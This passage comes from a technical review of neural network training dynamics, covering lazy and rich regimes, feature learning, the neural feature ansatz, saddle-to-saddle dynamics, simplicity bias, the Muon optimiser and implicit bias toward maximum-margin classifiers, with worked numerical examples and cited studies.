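| Each weight | 10 to 10.05 (up 0.5%) | 0.1 to 1 (10 times larger) |
| Kernel | 200 to 202 (up 1%) | 0.02 to 2 (100 times larger) |
| Weight at which the linearised network reaches the target | 10.05 | 5.05 |
| Real network's output at that weight | 101.0025 | 25.5 |

In the first case, the straight-line approximation is almost perfect and the error shrinks exponentially. In the second, the approximation is useless because learning speeds up as the kernel grows, and the output follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a linear network.

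Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the slopes hardly change, and rich if the slopes and hidden features change substantially. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a test that needs only the starting point. For the squared error, training is lazy if

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the slopes)²

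is far below 1. The two starting points in the table have κ = 0.005 and κ = 49.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Subtracting the starting output of 100 leaves the kernel unchanged, so a network that computes w² − 100 starts at zero and can learn the target 1 lazily. Unequal weights can also make learning lazy when the output starts near zero. The factor √(λ² + 4a²) in the equation for unbalanced linear networks is this same kernel, w₁² + w₂², and it barely changes if the imbalance λ is large enough.

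Lazy training does not require a large network. Chizat and colleagues proved that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, with the loss divided by α². Over a fixed training time under gradient flow, the weights move by order 1/α, and the scaled output stays within order 1/α of the linearised model's output.

They demonstrated the two regimes in a teacher-student experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduced. The teacher has two inputs and three ReLU units. The student has 200 ReLU units, and its output is the average of their contributions, multiplied by a scale α. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three units, so the student learned the teacher's features. With α = 30, the weight vectors hardly moved, and the student reduced the loss by combining the random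 features it started with.

In two dimensions, random features already cover most directions, so the difference matters more with many inputs. In the original experiments, Chizat and colleagues also trained student networks with 50 units on 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each. The networks' error on new data rose with the scale of the initial weights, then levelled off at the linearised model's error.

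They found a large gap on CIFAR10 as well, using widened versions of two standard image networks:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |

This comparison is harder to interpret than the teacher-student one, because the linearised networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to directions with very small eigenvalues, along which training is extremely slow. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4% accuracy. Part of the gap therefore comes from slow training, but their results make it unlikely that lazy training explains the success of ordinary image networks.

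### Keeping wide networks in the rich regime

Making a network wider can unintentionally push it into the lazy regime. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of n hidden units, divided by √n. This keeps the initial output at a reasonable size, because random contributions partly cancel. But training can move all the contributions in the same direction, so raising the output by 1 requires each to change by only 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 units. If the sum is divided by n instead, each contribution has to change by about 1, however wide the network is.

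The maximal update parameterisation extends this idea to all the layers of a deep network. It sets quantities such as the learning rate and the initial weight size to a constant times a power of the width, with powers that keep the hidden features changing substantially as the width grows. The main theoretical result, as Simon and colleagues describe it, is that every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits, with either frozen or evolving features. In the limit with evolving features, the output is zero at the start but changes substantially at each step.

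When researchers trained transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard parameterisation but stayed nearly constant under the maximal update parameterisation. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why reusing settings works at the widths people use.

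### Finding the relevant directions

"Rich" only means that the features change. To work out what they become, theorists study targets whose relevant features are known in advance. In a multi-index model, the target depends on d inputs only through k weighted sums of them, where k is much smaller than d. A single-index model is the case k = 1. For example, the target might depend on 1,000 inputs only through z = u·x, and learning the feature then means finding the direction u.

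Early in training, the gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is roughly an average of the inputs, each multiplied by its target and by the unit's own slope. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, directions irrelevant to the target cancel out of this average, except for the direction in which the unit already points. The remaining gradient moves the weights towards the relevant directions. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks can learn targets that depend on only some input directions from fewer examples than kernel methods, whose features are fixed.

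Some relevant directions are harder to find. If the target is z², then x and −x have the same target, and the average of target times input is zero. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) defines a hard direction as one whose coordinate averages to zero even when the target and the other relevant coordinates are known. If a target treats two coordinates z₁ and z₂ symmetrically, z₁ + z₂ is typically easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard.

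In their account, gradient descent learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps and arrives near a saddle point. A random weight vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with any hard direction, which training has to amplify. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, determines whether it can. If the number of examples per input dimension, δ = n/d, is above a threshold δ_NN, the Hessian develops a direction of negative curvature that points partly along the hard directions, so the loss falls as the weights move that way. Below the threshold, sampling noise obscures the hard directions in the Hessian.

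For the target z², Montanari and Wang trained a network with one hidden unit and the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. They predicted a threshold of about 6.0, which closely matched simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs. The best spectral method, which finds u from the eigenvectors of a weighted average of the data, has a threshold of 0.5. With 4,000 inputs, gradient descent therefore needs about 24,000 examples, while the best spectral method needs about 2,000. The Hessian is also such a weighted average, but gradient descent does not weight the examples in the best way.

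Above the threshold, the network may fit its training data long before the unit aligns with u. In one run with 5,000 inputs and 87,500 examples, the training loss fell first, and performance on new data improved later, as the unit aligned with u. The delay grows as δ falls toward the threshold.

Montanari and Wang proved that the Hessian changes in this way after any sufficiently large fixed number of steps, as n and d grow together. Their claim that gradient descent then follows the new direction rests on a heuristic argument and simulations, not a proof. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, smooth hidden units, training of the first layer only, and either one hidden unit or many. The threshold also depends on the loss, learning rate, initial weights and activation function, so researchers can use it to look for settings that need less data.

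### How a network can lose a feature

A network can also lose a feature it has learned. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, analysed this in a very wide two-layer network that learns a single-index target from fresh examples at every step. Two numbers describe the network: *R*, the alignment between the hidden units and the input direction that the target depends on, and *a*, the size of the output weights. *R* changes quickly, while *a* changes slowly.

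A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the target is z − (z² − 1), and each hidden unit computes s + (s² − 1) from its own weighted sum s. Averaged over many units with alignment R, the network's output is

aR·z + aR²·(z² − 1)

A perfect fit needs aR = 1 and aR² = −1, which is impossible while a is positive. If a starts at 2, R quickly rises from 0 to about 0.16. The linear part is then 0.32, and the quadratic part is 0.05, which has the wrong sign. Training can slowly lower the loss further by making a larger and R smaller. By the time a reaches 100, R has fallen to about 0.01, the linear part has risen to 0.96, and the quadratic part has shrunk to 0.01. The loss has fallen throughout, but the hidden units have almost completely lost the relevant direction. If the target's quadratic part had the same sign as the hidden units', training would slowly shrink a and increase R instead.

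Imai and colleagues likewise conclude that the main nonlinear term in the data causes unlearning, and that the initial scale of the output weights can mitigate it. But this result depends largely on their starting point, where all output weights have the same positive value. In the example, units with an output weight of −1 that point in the opposite direction would fit the target exactly, but training from this start moves away from that solution.

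The analysis also assumes Gaussian inputs, batches that grow with the input dimension, and first-layer weights rescaled to a fixed length after every step. Simulations support the separation into a fast and a slow variable, but Imai and colleagues proved it only for small R.

### The neural feature ansatz

With photographs or text, nobody knows the relevant directions in advance. The neural feature ansatz is a proposed rule for what the first layer learns in such cases. ("Ansatz" is a term from physics for an educated guess at the form of a solution.) Let g be the list of slopes of the trained network's output with respect to each input number. The average gradient outer product, G, is the average of ggᵀ over the training examples, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which small changes to the input affect the output most. According to the ansatz,

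W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α

for some positive power α, where W₁ holds the first-layer weights. The first layer thus gives the most weight to the directions that matter most to the output. Similar relations seem to hold in deeper layers.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) measured correlations of 0.993, 0.970, 0.998 and 0.991 between the two sides on four tasks that involved classifying celebrity photographs. The correlation was higher when features were expected to change, such as in networks initialized near zero.

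The rule also works as a learning method on its own. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel method to the data, computes G, uses it to stretch the inputs along the important directions, and repeats. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, ran it on 120 tabular datasets, and its accuracy averaged 85.10%, against 83.71% for the same kernel without learned features. So G contains useful information about features even without a neural network or backpropagation. However, the gain is modest and doesn't show that networks learn their features this way.

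For linear networks, the ansatz follows from the balance between layers. A two-layer network has G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers start balanced, W₂ᵀW₂ equals W₁W₁ᵀ throughout gradient flow, and substituting gives G = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so α = 1/2. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proved that α = 1/L for L layers. If the layers start out of balance, weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially, and the rule holds in the long run.

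The ansatz can fail in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a network can compute with two hidden units, one for each input, so that W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix. If the inputs are spread evenly, the output depends on both x₁ and x₂ for a quarter of them, so G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. No positive power of G is proportional to the identity.

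Boix-Adsera and colleagues looked for a relation that has to hold. With weight decay of strength λ, training can only settle where the pull of the loss on a weight matrix W exactly balances the decay. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ)·Σᵢ (slope of example i's loss with respect to the layer's input)·(the layer's input)ᵀ

In many cases, the right-hand side resembles a power of G, which helps explain why the ansatz usually works. The two differ in a constructed example where the target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so these dominate G. But x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient, so computing it takes larger weights, and x₃ and x₄ dominate W₁ᵀW₁. In a trained network, the cosine similarity between G and W₁ᵀW₁ was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 between the two sides of the new relation.

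In image networks, this relation held poorly for most of training and became accurate only near convergence, so it does not explain how the features develop. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, 2024) comes closer to an explanation. It traces the correlation to the way gradient updates align each layer's weights with the slopes of its outputs, but it solves the resulting dynamics only for early training.

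*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a weaker property, whether W₁ᵀW₁ and G have the same eigenvectors. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, gradient flow alone does not force the eigenvectors to align. They suggest that noise in training could cause the alignment, and they derive a related alignment for the tangent kernel. Their derivation assumes a squared loss and noise equally strong in every output direction, which ordinary small-batch training doesn't satisfy.

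### Layer-by-layer selection of features

Most of these results concern one hidden layer. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a mechanism for deep networks. They assume that the layers train one at a time and that each layer's initial weights are much smaller than those of the layer before it. For a short time, the incoming weights w of a hidden unit then change at each step by approximately

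η·(c₀·u + c₁·C·w)

where η is the learning rate and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that differ between units. If z is the representation from the layer below, u is the average of y·z and C is the average of y·zzᵀ over the training set. The first term pushes the weights towards whatever correlates directly with the target. The second amplifies the eigenvectors of C exponentially, the largest eigenvalues fastest, much as a linear network amplifies its strongest modes.

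Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent and Gaussian. No single input correlates with the target, so u is zero. But C links x₁ with x₂, and its two leading eigenvectors point along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The first layer therefore depends only on x₁ and x₂.

Dandi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that needs no backpropagation. At each layer, it keeps u and the leading eigenvectors of C, then passes the selected features through random weights and a nonlinear function to produce the input to the next layer. Each layer in effect selects features that are simple in terms of the previous representation and have a low-degree correlation with the target, meaning one that involves the feature itself or its square. A feature becomes learnable when this correlation rises above the sampling noise, so the algorithm can learn more features with more data.

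On this account, deep networks learn a complicated target efficiently only if each intermediate step has a simple correlation with the labels. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄, both u and C are zero apart from noise, so the first layer can't identify the relevant inputs. If the target is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first two terms reveal all four inputs. The next layer can then work with features that approximate x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, whose product is the four-way term.

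Dandi and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, using fully connected and convolutional networks. With little data and few training steps, it did better than gradient descent applied one layer at a time. It also learned structured image filters, and its features aligned with those that gradient descent learns early in training. Ordinary training updates all the layers together and continues for much longer. Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that the preference for large eigenvalues persists there.

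## Learning simple functions before complex ones

A linear network that starts from small weights learns the strongest modes first, and its loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each drop. Many nonlinear networks also fit simple functions before complex ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, but they disagree about what "simple" means, and the different meanings involve different mechanisms.

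### From one saddle point to the next

The best-developed explanation is saddle-to-saddle dynamics. When all the weights start very small, the output is close to zero and the weights lie near a saddle point at the origin. Most units stay small for a long time. One unit, or one direction shared by all the units, grows faster than the rest until it affects the output. The loss then drops quickly, and the network settles near another saddle point, where it fits the data about as well as it can with the units or directions that have grown so far. The loss plateaus again until another unit or direction grows.

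Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give a single account of this process for several kinds of layer in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. Their units can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that a network slides across an image) or attention heads (the components of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text). They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units, which means a low rank, or few modes, in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network.

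Part of this account has been proved. The best solution of a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient in every wider network, and under mild conditions it is a saddle point. For example, a network with one hidden unit has zero gradient when it reaches the lowest loss possible for its size. If we add a second unit with the same incoming weights and split the original outgoing weight between the two, 30% to one and 70% to the other, the output stays the same and the gradient is still zero. Adding a unit with zero weights has the same effect if such a unit outputs zero.

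Zhang and colleagues also proved that under gradient flow, units with equal weights stay equal and ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. While these relationships hold, a network with 100 units can behave like a network with two, and it can move from a one-unit solution to a two-unit solution without becoming more complex than a two-unit network.

Random initial weights don't satisfy these constraints exactly, so some mechanism has to keep training close to them. The argument is partly heuristic from this point on. Zhang and colleagues identified two such mechanisms in two-layer networks.

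In linear networks, the separation comes from the data. While the weights are small, their component along a mode of strength s grows like e^(st). If all components start at about ε, then by the time the strongest mode's component reaches order 1, the second strongest mode's component has reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001 and a second mode half as strong as the first, the second component is about 0.01. At that point, the incoming weights of all the hidden units lie along nearly the same line.

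In networks whose units depend quadratically on their incoming weights, the separation comes from the initial weights. The simplest example is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller is still at 0.038. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the smaller would be at 0.8 when the larger reached 1. Linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, belongs to the quadratic case, and its heads grow large one at a time.

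The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations with three modes.

| | Linear fully connected network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the separate stages | Unequal mode strengths in the data | Unequal initial sizes of the heads |
| Weights early in training | All units share a few directions | A few heads are large, the rest near zero |
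| Effect of adding units | Little change | Shorter plateaus |
| Effect of equally strong modes | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but do not disappear |

Plateaus can also appear when training does not start near a saddle point. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, and the loss fell exponentially before reaching plateaus. When the starting rank matched the rank the task needed, the loss fell exponentially throughout, yet the network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of rich training. An exponential loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training is lazy. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and intermediate-sized ones blur the plateaus but keep roughly the same order of learning.

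Zhang and colleagues suspect that networks with tanh units are an exception and do not generally show saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights first grow along a shared direction, as in a linear network. But gradient flow does not preserve that arrangement once the units leave their linear range, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle point. The paper's theorems about points of zero gradient and the relationships between weights that gradient flow preserves hold at any depth, but its account of how deep networks move between those points is a conjecture.

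### Predicting which unit grows next

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned the same picture into an algorithm that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. It applies to two-layer networks with very small initial weights. At any moment, a neuron is either active or dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. The utility of a dormant neuron is the average of

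(the neuron's output) × (target − network's output)

so it measures how well the neuron's output matches the remaining error. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

- Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of higher utility and slowly grows. Its direction changes much faster than its size. The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active.
- The active neurons together lower the loss until they can lower it no further. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

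A diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to follow by hand, predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient β is the product of two weights. A coefficient becomes active when the average product of its input and the remaining error, summed over time, reaches a threshold. With time suitably rescaled, the threshold is 1.

Suppose the target is 2x₁ + x₂, and the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. At the start, the loss is 3.5, and the average product with the target is 2.5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The first coefficient becomes active at time 1/2.5 = 0.4. The best fit using x₁ alone is β₁ = 2.5, and the loss drops to 0.375, where it plateaus. The average product of x₂ with the remaining error is then 0.75, because x₁ already accounts for much of what x₂ could predict. The second coefficient had accumulated 0.8 by time 0.4, so it needs another 0.27 units of time to reach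 the threshold of 1. β₁ then falls from its overestimate of 2.5 to 2, β₂ rises to 1, and the network fits the target exactly.

Kunin and colleagues proved that for diagonal linear networks, the algorithm and gradient flow pass through the same sequence of solutions as the initial weights shrink to zero. They conjecture that the same holds for fully connected linear networks, and their simulations agree. They also recovered an earlier result that when linear attention is trained to do regression from examples in its input, the heads learn the directions of greatest variance in the inputs one at a time. For a network learning modular addition, the algorithm predicts that Fourier features appear in order of their size in the data.

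The algorithm covers only two-layer networks, and many real loss curves have no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small transitions. This is plausible, but training without transitions would also produce a smooth curve, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell whether transitions occurred.

### The first escape in deep networks

For deep nonlinear networks, most proved results concern only the first saddle point. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the directions in which the weights can leave the origin. Near the origin, the weights settle into a direction before they grow much, and then keep growing in that direction. The optimal escape direction is the one in which they grow fastest.

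Bantzis and colleagues proved that the deeper layers are close to rank one in this direction. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most order 1/√ℓ of the sum of squared singular values. The ReLU functions also have less and less effect in deeper layers. However, the constants in the bound are large. If the escape is half as fast as the maximum allowed by the size of the data and the gradient, the bound gives no information about layers before roughly the 450th.

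The effect itself appears much earlier. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights and saw two plateaus. After the first, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training.

The early layers need not be rank one, even in theory. Bantzis and colleagues studied a network with three layers of weights on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. If every layer has rank one, the network amounts to a single ReLU unit, and the best escape speed is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5 by letting the network compute a multiple of max(0, |x₁| − |x₂|). This function is zero at six of the eight points and positive at the other two, which are opposite each other and have the same target. In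 experiments that kept the total size of the weights fixed, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that, after the first escape, deep ReLU networks pass through saddle points of increasing bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which a function can pass all its information. To prove this, they would have to show that wide networks usually find the optimal escape direction, even though finding it is computationally hard in the worst case, and that the nearly rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle point.

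Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, asked how long the first plateau lasts when the activation function is smooth, as tanh is. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. The time to escape is proportional to

- 1/Γ if r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- 1/(Γ·ε^(r − 2)) if r is 3 or more

where Γ is the length of the average of yx, the target times the input. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the plateau with two small layers, makes it ten times longer with three and a hundred times longer with four. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality.

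The proof uses an approximate version of the balance between layers. The balance drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation function and z is a unit's summed input. This expression is zero for linear and ReLU units. For tanh it is about −2z³/3 when z is small, so the drift is negligible until the network has left the saddle point.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on MNIST and CIFAR10 images. They measured Γ from the training set, fitted one constant for each r at a single starting scale, and closely predicted the escape times under other conditions. The law requires Γ to be above zero, so it does not cover a target such as z² with Gaussian inputs, where the average product of target and input is zero.

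Their analysis also suggests that networks do not always learn one feature at a time. If the network outputs a single number, it starts learning all the target's features together as it leaves the first saddle point, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs. Two features can cancel in Γ, which lengthens the plateau for both. So the end of the first plateau does not necessarily mean that the network has learned exactly one interpretable feature.

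In ordinary networks, there is better evidence for low rank than for saddle points. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. The largest singular values grew disproportionately during training, and the effective rank, a measure of how many singular values matter, generally fell. When the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except the last was set to zero, performance stayed close to that of the full network.

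A few directions grow faster than the rest both here and in saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Rank rises in saddle-to-saddle dynamics because the theory starts from weights near zero, whereas it falls here because ordinary random matrices start with many singular values of similar size. Yunis also found that neighbouring layers were not balanced at the start and aligned only weakly later, so the solvable models don't capture much of what happens in these networks.

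### Low frequencies and low-order statistics

"Simple" can also mean slowly varying. Spectral bias is the tendency to fit low-frequency components of a target before high-frequency ones. The neural tangent kernel offers one explanation, because its eigenvalues determine how fast a linearised network learns each component. For common architectures, these eigenvalues are much larger for simple functions, according to work cited in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). Suppose the target is sin x + sin 10x and the eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to 1/k². The error in sin 10x then takes 100 times as long to halve as the error in sin x.

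This mechanism involves no saddle points and no change in the hidden features, so even a lazy network can have a spectral bias. Measuring simplicity by frequency can also rank functions differently than measuring it by the number of units. One ReLU unit computes a function with a single kink, which is as simple as a ReLU network can get by number of units, but the kink has components at arbitrarily high frequencies.

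Distributional simplicity bias is a network's tendency to use low-order statistics of the data first, such as the average of each input and the correlations between pairs, and only later use patterns that involve more inputs at once. If the label is the product of two inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random, the correlation between the inputs distinguishes the classes, but their averages do not. If the label is the product of three such inputs, pairwise correlations do not distinguish the classes either.

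Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 relied first on means and correlations and later on higher-order statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reports that early in training, networks do well on artificial data that match only the low-order statistics of the training set, but that they later lose this ability. This loss suggests that the network replaces its early decision process instead of adding to it.

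In text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, which measure how often each sequence of n consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs. A bigram model, with n = 2, predicts the next token from the current one alone, so after "New" it might favour "York" whatever came before. The same paper reports that, at an early stage of training, language models predict text generated from such frequencies well. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describes a similar bias in terms of interactions between tokens.

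Traces of the bigram predictor may survive training. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found small subnetworks in fully trained language models that reproduce bigram predictions. These subnetworks are mostly in the first layers and can make up less than 0.2% of a model's weights, but removing them badly damaged the models. This fits the idea that later learning builds on an early bigram stage, although it doesn't show when the subnetworks formed.

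### An equally informative feature that networks ignored

If a network learns a simple feature first and that feature is enough to fit the data, little error remains to drive it to learn anything else. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how far this can go. Each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR10 photograph. Images in one class always showed a zero and a car, and images in the other always showed a one and a truck. A network could therefore predict the label from the digit, the vehicle or both.

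After training, Shah and colleagues randomised either the digit half or the vehicle half of each test image, leaving the other half and the label unchanged. The networks' score fell to 0.5, the level of chance, when the digits were random, but stayed at 1.0 when the vehicles were. Changing the vehicles also left the distribution of output scores essentially the same. The networks' decisions therefore depended only on the digit.

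Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes. They built artificial datasets with 50 input coordinates, where a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes and each of the others needs several thresholds. Any coordinate alone was enough to predict the class perfectly, but the networks again used only the simplest one. When noise limited that coordinate to at most 95% accuracy, the networks still relied on it exclusively and generalised worse than they could have.

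Shah and colleagues also proved that networks with one hidden layer have this bias on a simplified dataset. One coordinate is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. A second coordinate is 0 in one class and either −1 or +1 in the other. Either coordinate alone determines the label, but if the second coordinate's two signs are equally common, its average product with the label is zero. It then contributes nothing to Γ, so when a network starts near zero, gradient descent initially gets no signal from it.

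The behaviour persisted across architectures and optimisers. Averaging several networks did not remove the bias, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the bias explains several weaknesses of ordinary networks, such as relying on an image's background or being confidently wrong when the background does not match the object. The results on constructed datasets make this plausible, but natural images rarely contain one simple feature that predicts the label perfectly.

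Changing the input shows which half of it determines the output, but the hidden layers may still encode the other half. Yunis probed the middle layers of networks for information about CIFAR images. The results were substantially worse for networks from early rounds of a procedure meant to diversify what they learn than for networks from later rounds. So a different training procedure can increase the information a network extracts about a harder feature, even when the data stays the same.

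### Muon and the order of learning

The theories described so far assume gradient descent. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, changes the weights differently. It averages the gradient for each weight matrix over recent steps, then gives all the modes that make up this average approximately the same strength before updating the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how this affects simplicity bias. Its theory uses spectral gradient descent, which makes the strengths exactly equal and does no averaging.

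In a two-layer linear network, the strength of each mode is the product of two numbers, one from each layer. Spectral gradient descent makes both numbers grow at rate 1, regardless of the other number's size or the remaining error. If both start near zero, their product at time t is about t², so a mode with target strength s reaches it at about time √s. All modes grow together, and the weakest reach their targets first.

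For the four living things and seven properties, this reverses the order in which the network completes the modes. It finishes learning the difference between the canary and the salmon at time 0.71, the difference between animals and plants at 0.93, and the properties common to all living things at 1.15. The predicted value for the salmon flying falls to about −0.26 before returning to zero, so the network never falsely predicts that a salmon flies.

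Dragutinović and colleagues derived a similar result for linear attention, assuming that the initial weights line up with the structure of the inputs. Spectral gradient descent trains all the heads at once and avoids the saddle points. This explains its speed, but a network that learns everything at once may also fail to learn structure that its tasks share.

The test used a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources connected through a shared hidden layer. The task was always to map the numbers 1 to 4 to the same four vectors, but each input source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs of an input source and an output source. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches of examples, and spectral gradient descent both fitted these pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the unseen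 pairs, and its hidden layer had an approximate rank of four, the minimum the task requires. The network trained with spectral gradient descent failed on the unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank.

Full Muon had a similar effect on a small transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers, in steps that included 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 but not −2. With SGD, the transformer handled −2 almost as well as the familiar step of 2, but with Muon it handled −2 poorly. Presenting the data in a planned order did not help, but controlling the order in which the weights learned did.

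Learning in stages isn't always an advantage, though. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit. They then tested convolutional networks on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. The SGD network relied more on the digit, and the Muon network more on the pixel. But when they trained with a brighter pixel, Muon became better than SGD at recognising digits without it. Their explanation is that SGD favours whichever feature is stronger, which helps when that is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel, while Muon learns both from the start.

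The results on these tasks show that whether a network learns simple features first depends on its optimiser as well as the network itself. They do not establish that large language models trained with Muon generalise worse, because all of the tasks are small and some were built so that only a shared solution would generalise.

### Simple data or a simplicity-biased learner

The order of learning might still come mostly from the data. Natural images and text contain many common patterns that involve only a few pixels or words, and almost any method that reduces its error gradually would learn these early. Several results support this. In linear networks, making the modes equally strong removes every plateau except the first. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, a change in brightness reversed which optimiser did better.

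But the order can also depend on the network and the training algorithm. A shallow linear network learns all the modes of the four living things at the same rate, a deeper one learns the strongest first, and spectral gradient descent finishes learning the weakest first. Linear self-attention is the clearest evidence that the data alone don't explain the stages, since it still learns in stages when all the modes in the data are equally strong.

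Part of the bias may also exist before training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), who estimated how likely random weights that fit the training data are to produce each function. The estimates correlated well with how often SGD found each function. This suggests that the architecture makes some functions much easier to reach than others, though it concerns the function the network has learned by the end of training, not the order in which it learns.

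For language models, the two explanations are harder to separate. Bigram frequencies capture much of the regularity in text, and a network needs only a very simple mechanism to predict the next token from the current one. Either explanation would therefore predict an early bigram stage.

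## How training selects one solution among many that fit

Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It is easiest to see in a model with a single layer of weights.

Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to output 5 for the single input (1, 2). Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient of the squared error always points along the input, so gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2). If it starts at zero, it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If it starts at (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8), because training never changes the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the input. For the new input (1, 0), the first solution gives 1 and the second gives 3.4.

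Classifiers usually train with a different kind of loss, and in a linear classifier the starting point eventually stops mattering.

### The maximum-margin classifier

A linear classifier with weights w classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the data are separable when some w makes y(w·x) positive for every example. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), falls as y(w·x) grows but never reaches zero, and it is close to e^(−y(w·x)) when y(w·x) is large. After the classifier has separated the data, scaling up w lowers the loss further, so the norm of w grows without limit during training. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of w.

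Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Its weights ŵ have the smallest norm that still gives y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example. For almost every separable dataset,

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t)

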